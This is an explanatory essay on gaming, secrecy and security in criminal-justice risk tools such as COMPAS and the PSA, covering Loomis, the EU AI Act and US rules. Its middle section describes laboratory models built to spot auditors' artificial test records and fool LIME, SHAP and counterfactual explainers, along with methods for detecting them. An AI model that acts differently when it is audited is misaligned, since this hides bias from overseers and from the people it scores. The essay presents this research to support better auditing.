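Some changes people make in response to a rule are welcome. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) define gaming as a change that affects the prediction but not the true outcome, and improvement as one that affects both.

Suppose a risk tool gives lower scores to people with jobs. A man who falsely claims to have a job is gaming the tool, while one who finds work and becomes less likely to reoffend because of it has improved. But a man might also find work and remain just as likely to reoffend, because employment was a sign of a settled life, not a cause of it. By this definition he has gamed the tool too, even though he reported his job truthfully.

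Whether publishing the weight on employment is harmful therefore depends partly on whether work reduces reoffending. We can't tell this from a risk model, which shows only that employed people reoffend less often. Miller and colleagues prove that designing rules that encourage improvement requires solving this kind of cause-and-effect problem.

A rule can still encourage people to improve by rewarding something that has no effect itself. A payslip doesn't stop anyone from reoffending, but if finding a job is easier than forging a payslip, a rule that rewards payslips will encourage people to find jobs, as long as the rule isn't secret. If work reduces reoffending, some of them will become less likely to reoffend.

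### How much of a risk tool can people game?

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game algorithms in fewer situations than companies and governments often claim. They ask how closely an input is tied to what the decision should depend on, how easily people can change it, and whether changing it would lead to a wrong decision. The table applies the last two questions to common inputs of risk tools.

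| Input | Can the defendant alter it? | Would that make the decision wrong? | Does secrecy help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, convictions, missed hearings | No, unless he can get into the records | Yes, if he did | No |
| Job, address | Yes, but staff can check | Only if the claim is false or the change doesn't affect his risk | Slightly |
| Friends, attitudes | Yes, and staff can rarely check | Usually | Somewhat |

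Cofone and Strandburg conclude that blanket claims about gaming are "over-blown" and that information can often be disclosed in ways that benefit society. In NYU Law's *Inner Workings*, Strandburg says they felt the gaming argument was sometimes an excuse to avoid debating trade secrecy. Hardt and colleagues say only that secrecy may be necessary in some cases, which is compatible with Cofone and Strandburg's conclusion. For risk scores, the best candidates for secrecy are the inputs in the last row.

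Vendors also have a commercial reason for secrecy, since a company may not invest in a model that competitors can copy. Rudin and colleagues accept that this is reasonable in general but say that criminal justice doesn't need it, because simple public models predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS. In a later reply to critics, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, give an example of such a model. It predicts an arrest for:

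- men aged 19 or 20
- people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

They don't recommend using this model, but anyone can see what it does and criticise it. A defendant also couldn't lower his result by lying about his friends.

Secrecy offers even less protection against insiders, who can alter a record or override a score without knowing the weights. It may also protect the insiders themselves. Immigration officials rewrote their detention tool several times before a lawsuit made its rules public.

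### What outsiders worked out about COMPAS

Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the COMPAS formula from public records in Broward County, Florida. They started with the description in the vendor's own guide:

violent recidivism score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

Each w is a weight, and the weights can differ. Only the two age terms lower the score, so the lowest possible score at any age should belong to someone with no criminal history whose first arrest was the current one. The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of age alone by plotting everyone's score against age and tracing the bottom edge of the plot.

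The bottom edge was a curve, but it would have been a straight line if the formula in the guide were exact. Ageing from 20 to 30 was estimated to lower the raw violence score by about 0.93, and ageing from 50 to 60 by only 0.26. Criminal history explained surprisingly little of what remained after removing the effect of age.

Rudin and colleagues found people with long criminal records and low scores. One man had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon. Another had 9 arrests, and his earlier charges included attempted first-degree murder. Both were in decile 1 for violence, the lowest-risk group. Rudin and colleagues argue that this should be impossible unless someone entered the data wrongly or left some out. However, their other finding suggests that a man with a long record could get a low score from correct data if criminal history has little weight.

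The reconstruction has large gaps, and only the vendor could confirm the result. The researchers lacked the 12 items on work and education and the 10 on substance abuse. Their criminal history data may have differed from what the sheriff's office entered, and they may have combined the items differently. They also assumed that their data included people with the lowest possible score at most ages, an assumption they could only partly check.

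Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for Northpointe, called the formula in the guide a "clearly informal description" written for practitioners, as quoted by Rudin and colleagues. They also said that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, the link with criminal history became somewhat clearer, so their first estimate of it may have been too low.

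Another complaint was about the number of inputs. In an earlier dispute, equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* rejected the claim that the risk model uses all 137 items. Rudin and colleagues agree that the violence score uses at most 26 of them.

Jackson and Mendoza also said that every agency using the tools has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues answered that the person being scored doesn't have that access. They added that Northpointe now seemed to be trying to make its model public under a patent, which would protect the company's investment without hiding the formula.

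Outsiders may have recovered part of the formula despite its secrecy, but that part concerns age, which nobody can change. They couldn't recover the weights on work and drug use because they didn't have people's answers. An employee with access to completed questionnaires and raw scores could probably recover much more of it.

### State v. Loomis

The leading case on secret risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he drove it only afterwards. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. The judge cited the COMPAS report and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

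Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because he could not challenge the scientific validity of a secret formula and because the tool took his gender into account. All seven justices ruled against him, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2017.

The Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider a score when deciding whether someone is suitable for a diversion programme or what conditions to set for probation, but barred them from using it to make a sentence longer or shorter. It also required reports containing a score to warn the judge that the vendor has kept the weights secret. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* also lists required warnings that nobody had validated the tool in Wisconsin and that some studies have raised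 the possibility that it rates Black offenders too high.

These warnings tell a judge to be careful but don't explain how to correct a particular score. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, points out that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. If a judge learns that a defendant has just started drug treatment, she can't tell how much to adjust the score, because she doesn't know what the score already includes.

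Giving a defendant his answers but not the weights only partly helps him contest his score. With the formula, Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner whose assessment had the wrongly ticked box, could have calculated his score with and without the mistake to show what it had changed. If a vendor objects to publishing its formula, a court can let the defence's expert examine it under a protective order that forbids sharing it. The defendant could then contest his score without helping other defendants game the tool.

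### How a model can deceive an auditor

An auditor who can't see a model's formula can still test it by submitting records and studying the predictions. Two popular programs for this, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each fact in a person's record affected the prediction. They make many altered copies of the record, run them through the model and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. If changing the race in the copies tends to change the prediction, race gets a large weight.

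LIME can be deceived because its altered copies often don't look like records of real people. It adds random noise to each value, so a copy might show 2.4 convictions. A dishonest owner could build a model that detects such copies and applies a harmless rule to them but a discriminatory rule to real people.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models of this kind. For the COMPAS data, their discriminatory rule rated every Black defendant as high risk and everyone else as low risk, while the harmless rule used one or two invented features unrelated to race. They also built models for Communities and Crime, a dataset for predicting which places have high rates of violent crime. There, the discriminatory rule used the white share of the population. They built the models on 90% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

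| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime |
|---|---|---|
| Size of dataset | 6,172 defendants | 1,994 communities |
| LIME named an invented feature as most important (one feature) | 100% | 100% |
| SHAP no longer named race as most important (one feature) | 84% | 100% |
| SHAP no longer named race as most important (two features) | 67% | 71% |
| Model built to fool LIME still followed the discriminatory rule on real records | 100% | 100% |
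| Model built to fool SHAP still followed the discriminatory rule on real records | 91% | 75% |

LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. In one COMPAS example, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and the invented feature got a weight of 0.42. SHAP often still showed some influence from race, and the models built to fool it applied the discriminatory rule less reliably. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who uses both without announcing it is harder to deceive.

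These were laboratory models, and the experiment isn't evidence that any vendor has done this. Such extreme discrimination would also be obvious without either program, because an auditor who compared the results for real defendants would see that the model rated every Black defendant high risk and nobody else. The deception would be more useful for hiding a smaller bias that could pass for the effect of age or criminal history.

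There are also reasons not to conclude much about courts from results on the COMPAS data. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues criticise researchers for using the dataset as a standard test without accounting for the complexities of criminal justice.

Counterfactual explanations have a similar weakness. They describe the smallest change that would give someone a better result, such as one fewer missed hearing. Auditors can use them to check whether one group has to change more than another. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) used Communities and Crime and a German credit dataset to train models that appeared to treat groups equally. But slightly altering the records of a favoured group made the changes that group needed 2 to 20 times smaller. In a credit example, the alteration was a half-year change in age. The deception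 was less effective when the search for an explanation started from a slightly random point or when the model was simpler.

### Detecting the deception

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed a method to detect models that treat artificial records differently from real ones. The auditor collects real records and the model's outputs for them. For each altered copy of a record, the method checks whether the model's output fits its outputs for the most similar real records. If the outputs for the copies fit much worse than those for real records, the method gives the model a higher suspicion score.

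The test used the same three datasets as the original attack. With SHAP, honest models scored from −0.05 to 0.00 and deceptive ones from 0.12 to 0.25. With LIME, honest models scored from 0.07 to 0.11 and deceptive ones from 0.12 to 0.30. A threshold of 0.12 would have flagged every deceptive model and no honest ones. But with LIME, the gap between honest and deceptive models was only 0.01, and an auditor facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance where to set the threshold.

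A second method discards the suspicious copies, makes new ones and runs the explanation again. On the COMPAS data, race then reappeared among the most important factors. Other researchers have changed the explanation programs so that their copies look more like real records. *SHLIME* (2025) continues the work on such defences. A vendor who knew which defence an auditor used might be able to design a system to evade it. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test this.

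An auditor with access to past cases could use a simpler method: draw cases at random from the court's files, run them through the model and compare the results across groups. Because every record would be real, the model couldn't detect the audit by looking for artificial ones. Comparing the new scores with those the court originally received would also reveal whether the vendor had supplied a different version for the audit. If 5% of the original scores came out differently, a random sample of 60 cases would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Some mismatches could have innocent causes, such as a software update or a corrected record.

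This check works only if the auditor chooses the cases. An agency that chose them could leave out the ones it had altered. The records must also be accurate, since a false conviction entered before the original assessment would produce the same wrong score both times.

### Which details should stay secret?

| Detail | What secrecy protects | Who should see it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on age and criminal record | Almost nothing | Everyone |
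| Weights on answers staff can't check | Some protection against tailored lies | The defence and auditors, under a protective order if necessary |
| Training data | Privacy, and some protection against targeted poisoning | Auditors and approved researchers, without names |
| Current patrol forecasts | Patrols that criminals could otherwise avoid | Police and auditors |
| An auditor's test cases and timing | The audit itself | Only the auditor until the test is over |
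| Passwords and access keys | All the records and rules they unlock | Only the account holder |

Publishing the weights on criminal records has worked for the PSA, whose points have been public since at least 2016. Excluding answers that staff can't verify would protect the risk score better than hiding their weights.

Whether to publish training data is a harder decision. An adversary could use the data to choose which labels to change, but ProPublica's release of its Broward County data let other researchers find its sampling mistake and question its analysis of race. Removing names protects privacy only partly, because a rare combination of age, charge and arrest date can still identify someone.

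Patrol forecasts lose most of their value to criminals with time. In the earlier worked example, a report's effect on the forecast halves every three and a half days, so only about 0.1% of it remains after five weeks. Police could publish forecasts after a similar delay so that residents could see which streets the software had targeted. Detailed old forecasts would still help someone who filed false reports check whether those reports had worked, as PredPol's leaked forecasts could have done. Publishing only neighbourhood totals would make that harder, but it would also hide a forecast that kept sending officers to one person's door.

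## Should these systems be treated as security-sensitive?

Courts and police forces should treat a risk score or crime forecast as security-sensitive if people act on it. Its owner would then have to plan for accidental error and for deliberate manipulation, mostly by staff and officials with legitimate access. Current law requires only part of this planning. Many rules focus on who can see or steal data. The most specific rule on manipulated data and models, Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, will not apply to police and court tools until December 2027.

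### The argument

The case for treating a tool this way has four premises:

- The tool's output affects someone's liberty or safety.
- Somebody would gain if the output changed.
- That person can reach the data, the rules or the output.
- Ordinary checks would probably miss the change.

An agency can test each premise by examining its own system, without waiting for a confirmed attack. The premises fit some tools much better than others. An attacker would gain more from altering ICE's detention tool, which New York staff almost always followed, than Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, which few of the judges Pruss interviewed used regularly. Staff can also alter far more of the inputs to a PSA score than the defendant can.

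How much to spend is a separate question. A ten-minute check on each of 1,000 assessments takes 167 hours, or roughly a month of one employee's time. If the checks prevented a single wrongful month in jail, the county would have used about a month of office work to do it.

### Where the argument came from

Comiter (2019) makes a broad version of this argument in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, written for Harvard's Belfer Center. He names law enforcement as one of the five areas most exposed to attacks on AI. His policing examples are facial recognition and software that identifies a gun from the sound of a shot. He thinks criminals might one day deceive the gunshot software with a "smart silencer". He mentions risk scores only when discussing the drawbacks of his proposals, where he says it will be hard to make AI that helps set bond both secure and verifiably fair. A footnote gives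 COMPAS as an example.

Comiter's reasons for worrying about the police apply to many courts too. Most agencies are small and buy software off the shelf, and each has too little buying power to demand strong security. Comiter also argues that nobody can simply patch these weaknesses, because they come from the way AI learns patterns from data. That claim, his main technical one, is less relevant here because an employee who enters a false answer in a PSA form doesn't exploit any such weakness.

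In the same summer, SHERPA, an EU-funded project on the ethics of AI and big data, published a study of attacks on machine learning. De Montfort University's *Research shows humans are attacking artificial intelligence systems* reported that such attacks already happened regularly and were hard to identify. Most were attempts to manipulate search engines, social media and recommendation systems. Patel (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against AI*, described an industry selling fake ratings and followers, but wrote that attacks using specially crafted inputs, including those on classifiers, were still "purely academic". None of his examples came from a court or police force.

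Patel's *Security Issues, Dangers, And Implications of Smart Information Systems* (2019) introduces the SHERPA project's fictional scenarios for 2025, which include policing. The project imagined criminals breaking into forecasting software, but presented this as a plausible future, not as evidence of an attack.

Others made the general case for planning ahead. *Securing Artificial Intelligence*, from the European think tank interface, urged governments to identify the threats to machine learning in high-stakes decisions, starting with areas such as law enforcement. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists data poisoning and adversarial attacks among the threats to machine learning and has reviewed gaps in the usual security controls. The best support for treating recidivism scores and patrol forecasts as security-sensitive comes from the laboratory attacks and the documented misconduct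 by officials, most of which these writers did not discuss.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk.

One ban, in force since February 2025, covers AI that assesses someone's risk of committing an offence solely from profiling or personality traits. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's behaviour or reliability. The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. This exception relies on accurate records, since an invented arrest report could pass for an objective fact.

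The Act lists tools that predict reoffending without relying solely on profiling as high-risk when law enforcement authorities use them. It also lists AI that helps judges research facts and apply the law. It does not list forecasts about places alone, so it may impose no security requirements on software that only ranks blocks on a map. A simple points table may also fall outside the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. Lawyers could argue about whether this exclusion applies to the PSA, since researchers derived its points from past cases.

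Article 15 sets the security standard for high-risk systems. They must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, output or performance. Where appropriate, the safeguards must prevent, detect and respond to:

- poisoned training data
- tampering with ready-made components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err

The article also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

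The phrase "unauthorised third parties" leaves a large gap because it excludes insiders who are allowed to change the system or its data. The officials who rewrote ICE's detention tool had authority over its rules, and a police commander who downgrades a robbery may be allowed to edit the report. Other articles require automatic logs, human oversight and documentation of where training data came from. These would help an investigator, but they were mostly written for owners who want the system to work properly.

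The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, which includes law enforcement AI (confirmed by National Law Review). According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, the stated reason was that technical standards and assessment bodies were not ready. The ban on predictions based solely on profiling remains in force. Older systems may have longer, because the original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk tools comply, and the guide lists no change to that date.

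The United Kingdom relies mainly on voluntary guidance. Central government departments must publish records of their algorithmic tools, but police forces do not have to. Police forces had published only two such records by 2025, according to Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*.

### Rules in the United States

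The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services Security Policy* binds agencies and contractors that handle data from FBI systems, such as fingerprints and criminal histories. Most of it concerns access. Staff must pass background checks and log in with more than one proof of identity, and agencies must encrypt data and keep logs.

Version 6.0 of the policy, from December 2024, also requires tools that detect unauthorised changes to software and information, and checks that entered data is valid. The validity checks might reject a hearing dated 31 February, but they can't detect a clerk with a valid login deleting an accurate record of a missed hearing. The policy might not cover information that never came from the FBI, such as a defendant's answers in a COMPAS interview.

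In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that law enforcement tools for assessing individuals or forecasting crime are high-impact. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The memorandum does not bind state courts or local police.

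It also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules. ICE's detention tool might not have counted as AI, because officials set its point values themselves. To avoid this gap, an agency should decide which tools to protect based on the decisions they influence, whatever the technology.

Some states have rules of their own. Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk tools lets the public inspect the data and records behind a tool. It also lets defendants review the calculations and data behind their own scores, and vendors cannot refuse by claiming trade secrecy. A California law from the same year required pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years and publish the results. A few cities control whether police may use forecasts. The New Orleans ordinance, which the legal researcher Emily Silverman quotes, defines predictive policing broadly enough to include software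 that predicts offenders, victims, places or the frequency of crime.

| Rule | Theft and access | Altered data or models | Misuse by authorised officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes | Yes, including poisoning and evasion | No |
| FBI security policy | Yes, in detail | Unauthorised changes only | Logs may help to trace it |
| Federal memorandum M-25-21 | Mostly left to other rules | Through general testing and monitoring | Partly, through impact assessments and appeals |
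| Idaho's pretrial law | No | Indirectly, through public inspection | Indirectly, through public inspection |
| California's pretrial law | No | Only if validation reveals it | Only if validation reveals it |

### A programme for a court or police force

Comiter proposed that governments require security programmes for their own AI, and suggested that the US Justice Department could make such programmes a condition of grants to police. His proposal covered AI in general, and the measures below adapt it to risk scores and crime forecasts. The estimates of staff time are illustrative.

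The work starts with a written threat model, which lists who might want to change a result, what each of them can reach and how anyone would notice. Comiter suggests questions to ask about every dataset, such as how an adversary could have manipulated it, how staff prepared it and what is missing. In Washington, this could have shown that patrol commanders were under pressure over crime figures and that nobody outside patrol was checking how they classified crimes. A small agency might need a week to write a threat model. The danger is that it will list only hackers, and such a list would not have helped with ICE's detention tool.

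Comiter also recommends a map of which systems share data, so that an agency that finds a false record can tell which other systems received it. With such a map, Chicago's police could have sent corrections to every agency that had received a wrong risk score.

Every input should also have a provenance record that shows where it came from, who entered it and what it contained before any change. In Washington, a stored history and an automatic notice to the original officer would have made it much harder to reclassify a crime report secretly. Comiter mentions blockchains as one way to protect data, but a log on a separate system that staff can't edit would usually be enough. The main expense would be replacing old databases that overwrite earlier entries. A provenance record can't establish that an entry is true. If the Los Angeles officers accused of falsifying interview cards did so, the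 provenance records for those cards would have shown nothing wrong.

Next, a second person should check every field where a different answer would change the recommendation, without seeing the first person's answers. Software can identify these fields in each case. Such a check could have caught the miscounted jail time in San Francisco and the wrongly ticked box in Glenn Rodríguez's parole assessment. At San Francisco's volume of 8,134 assessments a year, spending five minutes on each would take about 680 hours, or about 230 if only a third of cases had such a field.

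If staff made a decisive mistake in 2% of those assessments, there would be about 163 mistakes a year. A second reader who caught nine out of ten would leave about 16. More would remain if both readers misunderstood rap sheets in the same way. An altered rap sheet would also mislead both readers, so staff should compare a random sample of rap sheets with the original court papers.

Anyone who wants to change a weight, cut-off or release matrix should have to record the reason and run the old and new rules on the same past cases. Someone outside the unit that uses the tool should then approve the change. For ICE's tool, the comparison would have shown people with unchanged records moving from low or medium risk to a higher level. But ICE's parent department already knew it was changing the scores to match staff practice, so an internal log would have made little difference. Outside approval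 could have forced officials to defend the changes before they took effect, instead of after years of litigation. If approval takes six weeks, though, a known mistake could stay in use that long unless the agency allows urgent corrections and reviews them later.

Before a tool goes into use, testers should try to manipulate it. For a checklist, they can change each field that someone could plausibly alter and record which changes reverse the result. For a patrol forecast, they can add invented reports to a test copy and count how many it takes to move a patrol, with and without randomised patrols. For a model that learns from court records, they can compare versions trained with ordinary and robust methods. Such tests could have shown that the PSA's question about past jail sentences needed to be checked twice. The work might take an analyst two weeks, and a vendor might resist giving access.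 The results would also help an attacker, so the agency should limit who sees the details until it has fixed the weak points.

Once the tool is running, monitoring can reveal shifts that no single case would show. If a county assesses 100 people a week and normally rates 20 of them as high risk, chance would usually keep the weekly figure between 12 and 28, so a week with 40 would need an explanation. Even a simple alarm would have caught the jump in recommendations to detain low-risk people at ICE's New York office, and an alarm for scores that never change would have caught the outdated ones in Chicago.

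Patel describes a "boiling frog" attack that evades such alarms, in which someone adds bad data so gradually that the system's baseline shifts with it. Comparing each month with a fixed earlier year as well as with the previous month makes this harder. The software is cheap, but staff have to investigate false alarms. An employee who altered one score a week would probably never trigger an alarm.

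Defendants and prisoners can find errors that staff miss, so they should see every input before a decision and have a quick way to correct mistakes, which Rodríguez lacked. Defendants have no reason to report mistakes in their favour, such as the one that preceded Lamonte Mims's release, so prosecutors need to see the inputs too. If this review took a lawyer ten extra minutes per case, 5,000 cases would require more than 800 extra hours, and some hearings might start later. Staff would also have to remove details that could identify a witness or informant.

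Finally, staff need a way to work without the tool when they no longer trust its data. A court could hold the hearing with the original records and no score, and a police force could use a patrol plan that supervisors drew up by hand. Louisiana's parole board lacks such a fallback, because a score alone can bar a prisoner from parole. Comiter recommends writing response plans in advance. Staff would need to practise using the plans, decisions might take longer, and judges and officers can also be biased or mistaken without a tool. Someone who expected a better result from a judge without a score might plant an obviously false entry to trigger the fallback.

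A small court that can't afford everything should start with the second check and the right to see inputs, because these also catch honest mistakes. It could skip most of the rest if its judges ignore the tool. Comiter would similarly exempt government systems where a successful attack would have no effect.

### Do bias and official misuse matter more than hackers?

The evidence so far suggests that these systems should be treated as security-sensitive, but an agency that spent its whole budget on keeping out intruders would miss two problems. The best-documented manipulation of a risk tool was by its owners, and biased arrest data can affect whole neighbourhoods even without an attack.

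Much of the programme above targets insiders, including senior ones. Outside approval of rule changes, monitoring and access to inputs would all make official misuse harder. They would do much less to reduce bias, because arrest records from a heavily patrolled area could have complete provenance, pass a second check and still give a distorted picture of crime. Correcting that distortion requires different data or a different outcome to predict. If an agency can afford only one project and its forecasts rely mainly on arrests, it should change the data.

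Security and fairness staff also need to talk to each other, because a fix for one problem can worsen the other. In laboratory tests, a rule meant to equalise errors between racial groups made models easier to poison.

### Can "security" become an excuse for secrecy?

Comiter advises agencies not to share data from critical AI systems by default. He also notes that common ways to check fairness, such as publishing data and models, are "worst practices" for security. A vendor could quote that advice to refuse almost any request for information about its system. EPIC's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, from a US privacy group, reports that trade-secret exemptions already often prevent people from learning which criminal justice tools their own area uses.

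Courts can limit secrecy by making an agency describe the attack it fears. The agency should have to say which input someone could change by using the information, and what harm would follow. Under that test, an agency could withhold tonight's patrol map but not the number of points a risk score adds for a past conviction. Comiter suggests that a trusted outside body could audit a system without publication. An audit suits records about identifiable people, but it is a poor substitute for publishing rules that nobody can exploit, because one auditor may miss what a defence lawyer or journalist would notice.

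Newly discovered weaknesses are harder to deal with. SHERPA's *D1.3 Cyberthreats and countermeasures* compares research on AI misuse to the disclosure of software flaws. Publishing a flaw may help attackers, but keeping it secret risks letting them find it before anyone fixes it. An auditor who found that any clerk could edit closed cases could tell the court privately and publish the finding after, say, 90 days. This would give the court time to fix the problem without letting it keep the flaw secret indefinitely.

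### Would a simple public checklist be enough?

A public checklist removes many opportunities for attack. If the points are printed on paper, a defence lawyer can recalculate the score and would notice a secret change to the weights. Poisoned records also can't affect the points until somebody updates them. Comiter gives an extreme example of the same reasoning. When he wrote, part of the US nuclear control system still used 1970s technology because newer computers would have brought too many vulnerabilities.

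However, publishing a tool's scoring rules does not protect its inputs. The PSA's points were public when someone made the mistake in Mims's assessment. ICE's tool also used a points table, but a secret one. Publishing its rules would have revealed the changes much earlier but would not by itself have reversed them.

A court that switches to a public checklist can therefore drop most of the work on models and training data. It still needs a record of who entered what, the second check, outside approval of rule changes, and a right to correct mistakes. If the checklist predicts about as well as the complex tool it replaces, switching is probably one of the cheapest security measures.

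### Does protecting a bad tool make it look legitimate?

PANELFIT's *Second scenario*, EU-funded guidance on AI and crime prediction, raises a similar concern that involving ethics and legal experts in security research may make a project look more legitimate without ensuring that it is ethical or lawful. In the same way, a police force might advertise that its risk score had passed a tampering test, even though its critics object to police scoring people at all.

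Jorgensen and colleagues found strong objections of that kind when they brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and 4 academics in the UK for a day to consider 13 uses of AI in policing. Mixed groups rated each use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable. All four groups that rated tools for predicting reoffending called them unacceptable. They objected to the idea itself, and one worksheet included the question of whether it would prevent reoffending. Participants thought it would be better to ask what could help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or work.

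Mapping crime hot spots got a better rating. All three groups that assessed it chose medium risk, which meant using it only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. They accepted the aim of planning where to send officers but disliked the reliance on arrest data and the idea that more arrests meant success.

Each group filled in one worksheet together, so the ratings can't show whether police and community representatives disagreed. But Jorgensen and colleagues cite interviews with 40 Police Scotland practitioners who were also averse to predictive risk assessment. The organisers recruited participants mainly through a police programme on racial inequality and asked them to consider racial bias, not tampering. Jorgensen and colleagues warn that the results do not represent public opinion, and that citing them to support adopting a technology would be a misuse.

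An agency should settle objections like these before it spends anything on security. Comiter proposes a "suitability test" that covers a system's value, how easy it is to attack, the damage an attack would do, what would be lost by not using it, and the alternatives. One possible result is a decision not to use AI. If the agency can't show that predicting reoffending helps anyone, it should drop the tool instead of protecting it.

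Many disputed tools are already in use, though, and people need protection from their errors in the meantime. If a score bars a prisoner from parole, he benefits from being able to correct it, and he can do so without accepting that the law is fair.

Other security measures may mainly protect the agency. Comiter points out that attacks on AI can protect people from an oppressive government, for example if Uyghurs in China wore patterned glasses to defeat facial recognition. Making the facial recognition harder to fool would help the government and harm the people being watched. So when a tool's purpose is in dispute, an agency should prioritize measures that the people it scores can use themselves, and should not keep the tool just because it passed a tampering test.
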